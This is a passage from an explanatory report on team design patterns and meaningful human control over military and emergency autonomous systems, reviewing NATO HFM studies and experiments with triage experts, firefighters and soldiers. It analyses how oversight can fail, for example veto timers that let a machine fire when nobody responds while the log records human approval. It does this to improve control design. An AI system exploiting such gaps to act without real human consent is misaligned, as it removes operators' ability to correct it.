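Three experienced navy experts discussed the design after a walkthrough, and a separate workshop of human-factors specialists compared it with what is known about multi-team systems. Participants found the highlighting clear and informative, but didn't accept that it gave insight into the machine's reasoning. They also had trouble reading the goal scores, and one asked how to compare a plan's large loss in anti-submarine warfare with its small gain in the safety of personnel. The lines between icons don't make this kind of judgement for the operator, who has to reach it before a veto timer expires.

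The machine also needs information from the crew. The evaluation of IMMENS pointed out that the system does not register orders that officers give each other by voice, so its version of the plan can diverge from the crew's. This could be disastrous with a veto timer. If an officer says "hold fire" aloud and everyone assumes the matter is settled, nobody may enter the veto on the screen. The boat would then fire when the timer ran out, and the log would record human approval.

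### Calling a play

Delegation by playbook is meant to settle much of the division of authority and information before the mission. Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the idea in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, modelling it on a sports team's playbook, which lets a coach call a complicated move with a single word because the players have practised it. An operator could similarly call "search the strait" and let the machines fill in the details, or specify some of them herself. This works only if the operator and the machines share a model of the tasks, arranged in a hierarchy from the whole mission down to single manoeuvres, so that she can give orders at any level.

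Some experimental evidence supports flexible delegation. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays (prepared moves), steering the robots from point to point, or doing both. The flexible interface improved system performance, although a game with fixed rules and equal sides suits prepared moves better than a war does.

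Barnhoorn and colleagues turned the playbook into a design pattern. In their demonstrator, a frigate is escorting a valuable ship, such as an oil tanker, through a narrow strait. The frigate is still dealing with a drone attack that wounded three of its crew when two fighter jets appear, six minutes away. IMMENS proposes a play. The command team can simulate its effect on the ship's air defence, change the settings and then decide whether to start it. Because the crew have trained with the play, they know roughly what the ship's systems will do next. A play can also include agreements about communication. The crew therefore already know much of what a display would otherwise have to show them during the attack.

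If no play fits the situation, the user has to give detailed instructions at short notice, probably when she is busiest. It can also be hard to know when to check a play's details and when to trust them, and plays may be difficult to adjust once they are running. According to the evaluation, plays may also suit proactive work badly. In anti-submarine warfare, for example, a ship continually provokes and responds to its opponent, and a competent submarine commander won't keep to moves that the plays anticipate.

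The word "play" also doesn't show who has authority. In Miller's metaphor, the person calls the play. In IMMENS, the machine proposes one and the command team decides. At level 5 of the naval scale, "play delegation", the machine picks the play and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. All three use prepared moves that people have approved in some sense, and the crew could train with the same playbook for each, but only the third lets the machine act without a response. Any pattern that includes plays should therefore specify who calls them and what happens if nobody responds.

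## What have NATO studies done with the patterns?

Allies need to describe these arrangements to each other as well as to their own crews. If a Dutch frigate hands control of an uncrewed boat to a British frigate mid-mission, both crews have to know what the boat will do when no operator responds to it. NATO is an obvious place to agree on such descriptions, and several of its research groups have worked on the underlying problem of human control.

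These groups belong to the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which member and partner countries do research together using their own national resources. One of its seven technical panels covers human factors and medicine, and that panel's project numbers begin with HFM. The projects may be task groups that work for years, workshops or symposia. They all produce research reports, which don't bind any country.

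### From research need to discussion aid

HFM-247 studied how people and autonomous systems can work together when the division of work changes. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation to this group, describes automation that explains the reasoning behind its recommendations and actions. People can then trust it where appropriate and focus their supervision elsewhere. For example, if cockpit software recommends another airport because fuel is low, a pilot who sees that reason can check whether the software also accounted for the fog there.

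The group's report listed "team design patterns for dynamic evolving behaviors" as a research need. NATO researchers had not adopted patterns at this stage.

The patterns developed since then meet only part of that need. A drawing with phases can show a planned change, such as the operator taking back control of the drone when people appear, but a team's behaviour can also change without a plan. Suppose the operator checks the drone's route before each of the first thirty flights, finds no mistakes and gradually stops checking. The pattern still shows the check because nobody has changed an order or a setting.

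The exploratory team ET-178, which produced the working definition of meaningful human control, brought the patterns closer to NATO's own work. In the October 2019 slides *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems*, van Diggelen (2019) presents the team's definition and then TNO's research on teaming. He describes the computer first as a tool, then as an isolated agent and then as a teammate, before turning to teams that change over time. After a slide headed "Runaway AI", he introduces patterns as a simple and intuitive way to design coherent teams and communicate about them.

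The patterns therefore serve as a design and discussion aid in these slides. The word "achieve" in the title overstates their role, because a drawing can't achieve meaningful human control.

A workshop on the subject, HFM-322, followed, and its report appeared in June 2023. The workshop could compare ways of keeping control but could not impose one.

### The HFM-330 report

Task group HFM-330 carried out the largest of these studies over about four years. Its final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

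The group concluded that meaningful human control depends on people, technology and organisations together, so engineers can't add it to a machine as a single feature. It also needs attention throughout the system's life. The group identified 17 possible methods for maintaining it. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* gives examples, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and organisational training, and adds that the group sees no universal solution.

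Neither article lists all 17 methods or mentions team design patterns. A pattern could easily count as a design guideline, but this does not show that NATO has endorsed the patterns as one of its methods. Even if the patterns are on the list, they are one possible method among 17, and the group has described the whole list as a basis for further research.

The report does share a way of thinking with the patterns. Its introduction divides control along three dimensions:

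- When people exercise it: in real time or beforehand.
- Who exercises it: one person or several.
- What kind of control it is: direct or indirect.

These three dimensions are close to those behind the five patterns of human control that van Diggelen and his Australian colleagues proposed. But the NATO version has two options per dimension instead of three, which gives 8 combinations instead of 27. It leaves out the options in which people and machines share control as a team.

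One of the report's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. If direct control means choosing the robot's actions and indirect control means setting its goals, the eight combinations could look like this for such a robot:

| When | Who | Kind | Possible arrangement | Matching pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | One | Direct | A soldier drives the robot and fires its weapon. | 1 |
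| Real time | Several | Direct | One soldier drives, another fires and a third looks out for civilians. | 2 |
| Real time | One | Indirect | A soldier marks the next chamber to search, and the robot finds its way there. | |
| Real time | Several | Indirect | Several soldiers agree on the next chamber, and the robot finds its way there. | |
| Prior | One | Direct | A soldier programs the route and the robot's action at each stop. | 3 |
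| Prior | Several | Direct | An engineer programs the route, and a commander programs what the robot does with its weapon. | |
| Prior | One | Indirect | A commander orders the robot to find out whether the tunnel is occupied. | 4 |
| Prior | Several | Indirect | A commander sets the goal, and a legal adviser sets limits on the use of force. | |

All of the five patterns except human-machine teaming fit into the table. The table also has room for prior control by several people, which is not one of the five.

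The group was right not to settle on a single method, as the tunnel example shows. Rock blocks radio signals, and whoever plans the route is unlikely to know whether families are sheltering inside. A sensible arrangement would combine prior control of the driving with real-time control of the weapon, and keep the weapon locked whenever the radio link fails.

A pattern could describe that arrangement on one page, but it wouldn't show whether the soldier can tell a rifle from a crutch on a dark, grainy video. To find out, the army needs to measure the soldier's situation awareness, and if the soldier does badly, it needs training or a better camera. The pattern is most useful early, when the team decides which questions to investigate with the other methods.

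### The bow-tie model

The HFM-330 group uses a "holistic bowtie model" to show how its methods relate to each other. The model links human-machine systems with organisations and societies, and with larger systems such as the Earth and space.

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues described the model before the final report came out, in the book chapter *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). Its ten authors include van Diggelen and Cavalcante Siebert. TNO used Cavalcante Siebert's work on operational design domains for its rules on where a weapon may act autonomously.

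A team design pattern covers a small part of this model. In the tunnel example, it would show the soldier and the robot, but not the school that trained the soldier, the ministry that bought the robot or the parliament that approved the mission. An organisation pattern could add the school and the ministry. The wider model is useful because a soldier's lack of control may result from an administrative decision made years earlier.

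The model covers almost everything from one soldier to space, so designers can use it as a checklist, but it is too broad to help them much with ranking what's on the list. An army that can afford only three of the 17 methods still has to choose which three, and a description of the actual team is probably a better place to start.

### From weapons to information

The symposium HFM-377 extended the debate on human control to information warfare, where the machine may be a program that reads and writes social media posts. Some of the symposium's papers drew on HFM-330's work before its final report was published.

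One of these areas is cognitive warfare, which aims to influence how people think and decide. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) argue that defenders will inevitably need AI to match the scale and tempo of the attacks. They frame the problem around "advanced persistent manipulators", roughly meaning organised actors who run long manipulation campaigns. They also examine which roles people should have in the defence, because the countermeasures affect freedom of expression and people's ability to make well-informed decisions in a democracy.

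Those are human values, so by TNO's definition, deciding whether to act against a post is a moral decision. A person should therefore make it, but this could take a lot of time. If software flags 10,000 posts a day and a person needs thirty seconds to judge each one, the work takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts, every day. If the software instead acts alone and is wrong about one post in a hundred, it acts against 100 legitimate posts a day.

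The existing patterns offer two solutions. People could set the rules beforehand and let the software apply them, which is called prior control. Or the software could act alone only when the action is harmless and easy to undo, such as collecting similar posts for an analyst, and leave anything that restricts speech to a person. The second is better where the rules are vague, because a single post from a foreign manipulation campaign can look much like one from an angry citizen.

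A diagram of one analyst and one program would leave out much of the problem. An army might detect the campaign, a civilian ministry might decide how to respond, and a private company might remove the accounts, with none of them in command of the others. The patterns developed for drones and boats mostly assume that the team shares an objective, but the company may care more about keeping its users than about the army's objective.

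In its summary of the symposium, NATO STO also warns against letting human factors become "the first victim of speed (again)". It calls for more research on how people and AI interact, for robust measures of meaningful human control, and for industry, researchers and governments to develop frameworks and funding together. The measures matter most for the patterns, because without an agreed way to measure control, a designer can't easily show that one pattern provides more of it than another.

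### Who uses the patterns outside the Netherlands?

Australia is the clearest case of cooperation, although it is a NATO partner rather than a member. Van Diggelen's two co-authors on the five-patterns paper are at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and his co-authors on cognitive warfare include people at the Australian defence department. These papers show that Australian researchers consider the approach worth studying, but not that the Australian forces use it.

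*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for the HFM-377 symposium from the British defence laboratory Dstl, is based on the HFM-330 group's work but starts from the life cycle of a system rather than from the team. It gives several reasons for involving people, including performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments, and notes that many defence applications will divide functions between people and AI to meet these aims. The paper states that it is not UK policy.

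Patterns would suit that division of functions well, but people tend not to recheck them as conditions change over the life cycle. For example, a unit might approve a pattern in which one operator supervises one surveillance drone, then lose staff over the next two years until the same operator supervises three. The approved drawing would still be on file and look reassuring, although it no longer described the team. Somebody has to be responsible for checking the pattern whenever the staffing, equipment or mission changes, and the pattern should probably name that person.

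*"New" Challenges for Future C2*, the 2025 paper on command and control, proposes team design patterns for headquarters staff. A program that drafts three plans for the commander has already rejected every other plan, and a pattern could give one officer the job of reviewing the rejected ones. Drawing the pattern would also show the staff that the officer needs time for this.

This is wider interest than a single Dutch laboratory could generate alone, but much of it isn't independent. According to a summary of his own work, van Diggelen chairs several NATO groups on meaningful human control. He also helped to develop the patterns, led both papers with Australian co-authors and contributed to the bow-tie chapter. This isn't improper, since NATO needs chairs who know the subject, but the patterns' appearance in these groups' work is weaker evidence of their value than if a group without one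 of their developers had used them.

### Does anyone have to use them?

Neither NATO nor any allied force appears to have a doctrine, standard or procurement rule that requires team design patterns. The nearest thing to official guidance is the European Defence Agency's guide to unmanned vessels, but van Tuijn and colleagues took ideas from the guide for their naval patterns, not the reverse. They intend those patterns to support discussion between designers, command staff and policy-makers, which is a voluntary use.

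One reason is that a requirement must be testable. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the five patterns that it remains unclear how to turn meaningful human control into verifiable requirements. If a navy's contract only required the supplier to provide a team design pattern, the supplier could comply by drawing an arrangement that doesn't work.

The HFM-330 report discusses how meaningful human control relates to NATO's principles of responsible AI. One principle, governability, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A navy could use a pattern to explain how its boats meet this principle, but it could explain this just as well in a page of ordinary prose.

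A modest rule might still be useful before the harder problems are solved. A buyer could ask every bidder to describe the handovers in the same format, including what the machine does if the operator doesn't respond and who is responsible for the result. This wouldn't prove that any of the designs was safe, but it would let the buyer compare them and make every bidder consider what happens when an operator doesn't respond.

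## What evidence is there that the patterns work?

A buyer who gets the same kind of drawing from every bidder still has to decide whether to believe the effects listed under each one. A pattern can "work" in three senses. It can help designers and users understand each other. It can also carry over from one field to another, such as from firefighting to naval patrols, and a library of patterns has little use if they don't. Commanders mostly care about the third sense, which is whether a team built on the pattern performs better or keeps its people in control. Success in one sense is weak evidence for the others, since a drawing can clearly describe a dangerous arrangement.

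### Do designers understand each other better?

The best evidence comes from healthcare. TU Delft's wiki page summarises a 2021 study by van Stijn and three colleagues, who used patterns to design ways to reduce harmful bias in a system for managing diabetes. According to the summary, the patterns described solutions "unambiguously", and researchers from several disciplines could use them. "Unambiguously" may be too strong, because the notation has used red for both direct work and a moral decision. Mark Neerincx, who helped to start the method, was also one of the study's four researchers.

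The people in that study were researchers. Military patterns are supposed to help officers, engineers and lawyers talk to each other, and these groups share much less vocabulary. A test of whether the patterns help them would be easy to run. Half of a mixed group could get an arrangement as a pattern, and the other half could get it as a page of ordinary prose. Everyone would then write down, without conferring, what the boat does if nobody answers its request. If the readers of the pattern agreed with each other more often and were right more often, that would be evidence that the drawing helps.

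### Do patterns carry over from one field to another?

Van Zoelen and colleagues addressed this question at their workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022, where groups worked on four cases: a burning factory, the repair of a mobile phone, the monitoring of wildlife over several years, and a social robot that talks with children in therapy. Each group invented the people involved, including their names and hobbies, and mapped how information flowed between them and the machines. The groups then listed what the machines should do and what good or bad effects might follow. Participants later turned the maps into general patterns in a series of online meetings.

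One of the three resulting patterns, "AI Performer and Human Validator", fitted all four cases. In this pattern, the machine does a task by itself and gives the person an overview without recommending anything. The person checks the overview and corrects it, and the machine learns from the corrections.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds. The organisers looked for patterns that fitted at least two of the cases, so the published patterns were bound to fit more than one. The fit is also rather loose. A firefighter checking a drone's picture of a fire may have a few seconds, while a biologist can recheck a doubtful bird call next week. The same diagram covers both, although the NATO working definition makes control depend on having enough time. Only the division of work transfers, so the designer has to establish in each new field whether the person can do her share.

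Van Zoelen and colleagues acknowledge that only a few domain experts took part, so the patterns may overlook practical constraints, and that nobody had yet evaluated the patterns in working systems. A harder test would be to give the three patterns to a team in a fifth field, such as mine clearance, and see whether the team found them useful and whether the listed effects appeared.

### Seven health professionals and a shortage of beds

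The most informative study of control took place in a simulated hospital. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to sort patients during a pandemic. Each patient could go home, to a general ward or to intensive care. There weren't enough beds for everyone, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision. The experts first sorted 16 patients alone, and then sorted a new set under each of three patterns:

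- Decision support: the program recommends a level of care and estimates the patient's chances of survival, and the expert decides.
- Dynamic task allocation: the program handles ordinary cases and passes the ones it classes as moral to the expert, who can change the allocation.
- Supervised autonomy: the program decides every case according to values that the expert stated beforehand. She watches but can't intervene.

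The experts thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Under decision support, they felt responsible for the patients and reported adequate control. Under dynamic task allocation, most had trouble keeping an overview, because each bed the program assigned left one fewer for the expert's own patients. They all liked being able to overrule it. Under supervised autonomy, all of them were uncomfortable, and one reported not feeling part of a team.

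None of the experts felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control, even when they thought the program was following those values. This counts against prior control, which many military patterns rely on. An officer who sets a drone's limits the evening before may have real influence over it and still not feel responsible for what it does.

But the experiment put prior control at a disadvantage. The pattern is supposed to let people revise their stated values after every task, whereas the experts answered the questionnaire once, before the second pattern, and the program reused their answers for the third. The questionnaire covered only whether to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender and family situation.

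The program's scoring rule suggests that the experts were right to be uneasy. Severe symptoms scored 3, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1, and each of the four preferences added or subtracted 0.25. A patient with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and one with at least 1.5 went to the ward. Suppose an expert gave priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents, perhaps meaning only to break ties between patients with equally severe symptoms. A 40-year-old mother who works as a nurse and has average symptoms would score 2 + 1 = 3 and go to intensive care. A 70-year-old male carpenter with no children and severe symptoms would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to the ward.

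The same rule undermines dynamic task allocation. The program passed patients with equal scores to the expert when only one bed was left. The nurse and the carpenter don't have equal scores, so the program would have kept both cases, although nearly anyone would call the choice between them a moral one. The expert could take the cases back, but only if she noticed them among all the others.

### What happened to the explanations?

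The programs could give a confidence level, the facts about a patient that had counted most, and the reasons for choosing one level of care over another. The experts hardly read these explanations. One said of supervised autonomy, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Several found the text too slow to read and wanted pictures instead, but all the experts said afterwards that the explanations were useful.

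The most common reason for opening an explanation was that the program had disagreed with the expert. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that a mistake they both make is unlikely to be rechecked.

Many experts took the advice under decision support when it differed from their own opinion. They assumed it represented what doctors generally decide, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, who had sorted the patients without any limit on beds. The pattern that gave people the strongest sense of control therefore also led many experts to follow laypeople's choices over their own judgement.

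People may also defer to machines on moral questions outside hospitals. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, cites a laboratory experiment in which working with an industrial robot made people more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good. It adds that most such research uses short encounters and a choice between two extremes. The triage task avoided the second limitation by including a middle option.

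Van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring whether the person feels in control, whether the team's behaviour follows the ethical guidelines, and whether it matches the person's own values. Their experiment mainly explored the feeling of control. For a weapon, the other two measures of meaningful human control matter more, because a confident operator who approves whatever the machine suggests would score well on the first.

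### How far do seven people get us?

The paper is inconsistent about even its simplest result, which pattern the experts preferred. It reports that three of the seven preferred decision support to the other two patterns, but also that five ranked it first. The difference may be due to two experts who wanted to combine it with dynamic task allocation. The paper also reports that all seven preferred decision support, which can't be right, because one favoured supervised autonomy on condition that a person could override the program.

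With so few experts, the number who picked decision support matters. If seven experts each picked one of three patterns at random, at least three would pick decision support about 43% of the time, and at least five would do so less than 5% of the time.

Every expert also used the three patterns in the same order, with the most autonomous one last. By then they had been sorting patients for most of a two-hour session and had just got used to being able to overrule the program. Some of their dislike of supervised autonomy could come from fatigue or from losing that power. Seven experts would have been enough to try all six possible orders.

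The study is more useful for checking individual claims than for choosing a winner. Van der Waa and colleagues had listed the expected advantages and disadvantages of each pattern beforehand, so we can set some of them against what the experts reported:

| Pattern | Expected effect | What the experts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | People feel in complete control. | Mostly yes, though many gave up their own choice when the advice differed. |
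| Decision support | People ignore explanations under time pressure. | Yes. |
| Dynamic task allocation | The machine reduces people's workload. | Work went faster, but most felt they had to watch the program's patients as well as their own. |
| Dynamic task allocation | People feel in control of all moral decisions. | They valued the power to overrule, but most struggled to keep an overview. |
| Supervised autonomy | People feel uncomfortable supervising. | Yes, all of them. |
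| Supervised autonomy | People improve the machine by repeating the questions about values. | No answer, because they answered the questions only once. |

The third row is probably the most valuable. Giving half the patients to a machine did not lower the workload for most of the experts, as the designers had expected, because the beds were shared. The same could happen to an operator who shares a limited number of missiles, or a single safe corridor, with a machine that acts on its own.

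### Nineteen firefighters and a gas cloud

Beuker and colleagues compared their three patterns in an online survey of a larger group, 19 firefighters with leading roles. The firefighters worked with the Informing Agent and the Advising Agent through a chlorine spill after a train accident and a sulphur dioxide leak from an industrial site. The researchers then showed them how the Deciding Agent would have handled three of the decisions and asked whether they would accept it.

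The answers depended heavily on the decision. For alerting the public, 14 of the 19 firefighters wanted the Advising Agent. For warning colleagues inside the danger zone, 14 were willing to let the Deciding Agent act by itself. They had no clear favourite for moving the measuring teams. Beuker and colleagues think the firefighters gave up control more readily when citizens' safety was less at stake. The consequences of a false alarm may also matter, since a town that gets an unnecessary warning may ignore later ones, whereas a colleague only has to step back.

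This fits the smaller evaluation by naval experts, who also saw a case for more than one level of automation. Designers may therefore need to ask which pattern is best for each decision rather than for the machine as a whole.

The survey also tested the firefighters' situation awareness by freezing the screen and asking them what was happening in the incident. They answered 87% of the questions correctly, with no difference between the Informing and Advising Agents. That could mean the choice between these patterns doesn't affect situation awareness, or that the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. A survey also lacks the distractions of a real fire, such as smoke and radio traffic, and Beuker and colleagues acknowledge the lack of pressure as a limitation.

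Specialists in hazardous substances rejected the advice on alerting the public 46% of the time, compared with 13% for commanders and policy makers. If each person made this decision once, five of the eleven specialists and one of the eight others rejected the advice. If expertise made no difference and the six rejections fell at random among the 19 people, at least five would come from specialists about 15% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. It deserves a follow-up because, if the gap is real, the people best able to check the advice are the least inclined to follow it, and a pattern that leaves the decision to "a human" should specify which human.

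### Eight soldiers on a treadmill

The trial closest to military use did not test a particular pattern. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues describe how eight soldiers walked through a virtual town on a treadmill, in a team with dog-shaped robots. In the scenario, an explosion had damaged a block of flats, and nobody knew whether it was an accident or an attack. One team had to find victims while another secretly gathered information about possible attackers. The design called for three soldiers and five unarmed robots in each team, with the robots given the abilities the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years.

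The researchers had deliberately not yet chosen any team design patterns, so the trial can't count for or against one. It was meant to uncover problems that a design would have to solve, and it found three:

- Several soldiers considered human control important, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions.
- They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing.
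- They found it hard to tell friend from foe, which here meant making sure that a robot in front of them wasn't the enemy's.

The first two problems call for conflicting solutions. The researchers responded with one requirement to limit communication and another to keep soldiers aware of the robot's location and activities. A small map might satisfy both, since a soldier can glance at it when she has a moment, while a request for approval makes her stop. The patterns described so far don't address the third problem, because they assume everybody knows which machines belong to the team.

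A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on values. They wanted robots to assist and people to remain responsible, and one soldier would always put care before speed. Their practical objections were that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground misses things a standing person would see, that it can't handcuff anyone, and that an enemy who spots it knows troops are nearby. The soldiers raised these points after an hour or so of imagining their job with a robot, and a drawing of a human head and a robot head wouldn't have prompted them to do so.

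A small group of experts can reveal most of the common faults in a design. If a problem would bother 30% of soldiers, the chance that at least one of eight runs into it is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. For a problem that affects 5%, the chance is only 34%. If eight soldiers report no problems, that is therefore weak evidence that the design has no rarer faults, which are often the ones that cause deaths.

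Expert opinion has a similar limit. A soldier knows from experience that nobody has time to read a paragraph during a house search, but she can't say how often she would miss a mislabelled target, because she wouldn't notice the ones she missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors in an experiment and count how many the soldiers catch.

### Robots at the fire school

The European research project TRADR applied one idea from the patterns, the work agreement, outside the laboratory. In *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) start from the premise that disaster teams need to adapt who does what to the situation, while respecting values such as safety, health and privacy. A work agreement makes this division of work explicit and lets the team change it.

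Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, report that TRADR built such agreements into its system, where users could see and adapt them. TRADR tried the system in a joint exercise at the fire brigade school in Rotterdam in June 2017, and evaluated it with users at a training plant there that November. The scenario was an industrial accident. Each team had a leader, two ground-robot operators and a drone operator, and entered the site several times to gather information. De Greeff, Mioch and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Robot-Assisted Disaster Response*, also describe firefighters using robots to enact a realistic mission at an industrial site.

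The exercises exposed a weakness that a simulation could easily hide. The agreements depended on information about who was doing which task, and some of it came from software that interpreted the team's conversation. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues call the software's results in November "disappointing". The developers had little data to train it on, the tasks had changed since earlier experiments, and the users weren't fluent in English and didn't stick to the proposed way of speaking. Short replies were also hard to interpret, because "yes" can only be understood as "yes, I will explore the area" if the preceding order is known.

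A sensible agreement can still fail if the machine doesn't correctly detect when it applies. For example, a leader might agree to let the software assign new tasks whenever both ground operators are busy. If the software doesn't register an operator's remark that she has finished, it will act on an agreement that no longer applies.

A field test like this is good evidence that a system can run outside the laboratory, and of what breaks when it does. But the robots, displays, speech software and agreements were all tested together, so we couldn't tell how much the agreements had contributed even if the mission went extremely well. To measure that, similar teams would have to do similar missions with the agreements switched off.

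### From proto-pattern to accepted entry

In principle, the library can record all this with the "proto" and "grounded" labels from the first TNO patterns. Designers first describe a solution and list its expected effects. They then build it into a prototype or simulation, test it with people who know the work, and revise it. If the expected effects appear, they change the pattern's label from "proto" to "grounded".

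TU Delft's page explains the two labels but doesn't identify which patterns have the second. It also sets no standard for giving a pattern that label, such as a minimum number of participants or a test by someone other than the inventor. Van der Waa and colleagues define a design pattern as an "evaluated" solution to a common problem, but they describe the advantages of their own three patterns as hypothesised, so by their definition the three were only candidates.

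TNO built an intelligence-analysis tool that could provide stronger tests. In their paper on information agents, Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that they would use it to find out which patterns make people and software most effective together, but they reported no results. The tool's users have to work out which explanation of an incident is most likely. Researchers could therefore invent an incident, decide its true explanation in advance, and compare how often people find it by hand, with the agents' help, or by leaving everything to the agents. Unlike the triage study, this test would not have to rely on how in control the users felt.

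Such a comparison should also last longer than one session. Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning*, note that researchers haven't thoroughly studied how people and robots learn from each other when they work together. An operator who reads every explanation in her first week may read none by her tenth, and a two-hour experiment would miss that change.

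A single status is too coarse for evidence like this. An editor might mark supervised autonomy "grounded" because it has been through an experiment, even though the experts were uncomfortable with it and never got to try its main means of control. Each entry would be more useful if it listed the pattern's expected effects separately, with who tested each one, on what task, with how many people, and what they found.

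## Can a pattern be turned into a specification and verified?

A designer can learn what usually happens under a pattern from a library entry with well-tested claims, but a buyer needs to know whether the operator will still be able to decide when using specific drones at their normal speed with the available crew. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that patterns support meaningful human control but don't guarantee it, and add that researchers don't yet understand well enough which conditions each setting requires.

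One condition they do name, that a takeover mustn't surprise the operator, is too vague to test. An engineer could replace it with "the operator gets an alert at least 19 seconds before the drone reaches the people", which can be tested on a finished drone. Turning a drawing into requirements like this takes several steps, which work much better for the machine than for the person.

### Agreeing on the words

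An ontology lists the kinds of thing that matter in a field and the relations between them, in a form that software can use. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2018) describes software that lets autonomous systems work in teams, and combines a general ontology of concepts such as actor, plan, goal and action with a more specific one for each field.

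For the surveillance drone, the most useful distinction would be between a person and a detection, which is a report by the drone's software that a person is there. The software can miss a person or mistake a tree stump for one. The drone has only its detections to go on, so it can't reliably follow the rule "alert the operator when a person is on your path". It can follow "alert the operator when you detect a person", but it would still comply with that rule if it missed a man lying under a tree.

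In the TRADR rescue project, the ontology also linked robots' capabilities to conditions around them. For example, mapping a building requires a laser scanner, and smoke can stop the scanner from working, so the software could warn that a planned task was likely to fail. A team design pattern could not represent this example because it has no symbol for smoke. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues report that the software successfully predicted such problems in the June 2017 exercise and that participants found the warnings useful.

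A shared vocabulary can also help when a team drifts from its original pattern, because someone has to notice and describe the new arrangement before anyone can check it. In *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues use an ontology so that people and AI agents can together recognise the patterns that emerge while they work.

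### Duties and prohibitions

Once the vocabulary is settled, designers can use deontic logic, the branch of logic for obligations and permissions, to state what each team member must, may and must not do. If O(*a*) means that action *a* is obligatory, then *a* is forbidden when O(not *a*) holds and permitted when it doesn't. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the examples of a ground robot that must notify its human partner when it detects a potentially hostile target, and a drone that is forbidden to fly above the village.

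They value this logic because software can reason about the rules and verify them. Suppose the surveillance drone must photograph every part of a field and must not fly over anyone. If the camera has to be directly above whatever it photographs and a farmer is standing in the northern corner, the drone can't obey both rules. Software can find this conflict before launch if someone has written down the rules and the camera's limitation. A person then has to decide which rule takes priority. For a small team, finding such conflicts early may be the most practical benefit of turning a pattern into a specification.

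Deontic logic also allows for broken rules. "The operator must answer" and "the operator didn't answer" can both be true, so designers can add a further duty for that case, such as "the drone must then turn away". Logicians have known since the 1960s that the standard version of the logic handles these second-best duties badly. It also can't represent time, and a handover depends on seconds, so for both reasons a usable specification needs more than "must" and "may".

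### Work agreements

Work agreements add the missing structure. The ontology of Mioch and colleagues has six core concepts, which act as the fields of an agreement. A handover needs at least two agreements, because in TRADR's version nobody can be creditor and debtor of the same agreement at the same time. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | The drone's duty | The operator's duty |
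|---|---|---|---|
| Creditor | The party to whom the debtor owes the duty | The operator | Her commander |
| Debtor | The party that must carry it out | The drone | The operator |
| Antecedent | The condition that triggers it | The drone detects a person on its path. | The alert appears on her screen. |
| Consequent | What the debtor must do | Alert her within 1 second and show recent images. | Take control or order the drone away within 19 seconds. |
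| Lifespan | When it stops applying | When the drone lands | When a colleague relieves her |
| Acceptance | Whether the parties have committed to it | Both accept before launch. | Both accept before launch. |

The right-hand column is the useful one. The drawing of the drone's handover showed the operator taking over, as if she always did. When her part is written as a duty with a deadline, the designer has to consider what happens if she misses it, and will probably add a third agreement under which the drone turns away.

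An agreement can be accepted without being active. The drone's duty might be accepted for a six-hour flight but active for only a few seconds after a detection makes its antecedent true. Van Diggelen and colleagues count the agreement as violated if the debtor misses the deadline. A log of violations would be much more informative than one that records an expired timer as human approval.

Acceptance is voluntary in their scheme, even for the machine, and the parties can generally cancel an agreement later. This makes sense for many orders. A drone ordered to return to base may have too little battery or may have detected hostile fire on the way, and it should report this instead of trying and failing. But a drone and a tired operator should not be able to agree to cancel the ban on flying low over people. For rules like this, van Diggelen and colleagues describe policies, which apply to a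 whole set of actors. They compare agreements to contracts and policies to laws. Moral limits seem to belong in policies, and the division of chores in agreements.

Duties become harder to define when several people could carry them out. In *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish duties that bind every member separately from duties that bind the group as a whole. If two operators share a screen and a group duty to answer, either can do it, but each may assume the other will. The thesis *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* addresses this kind of problem with a formal model for more than two actors. Its agreements specify whom to involve, how to notify them and whether a task should pass from a person to a robot. Thirteen firefighters and eleven TNO experts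 contributed to the research.

### From the agreement to the machine's code

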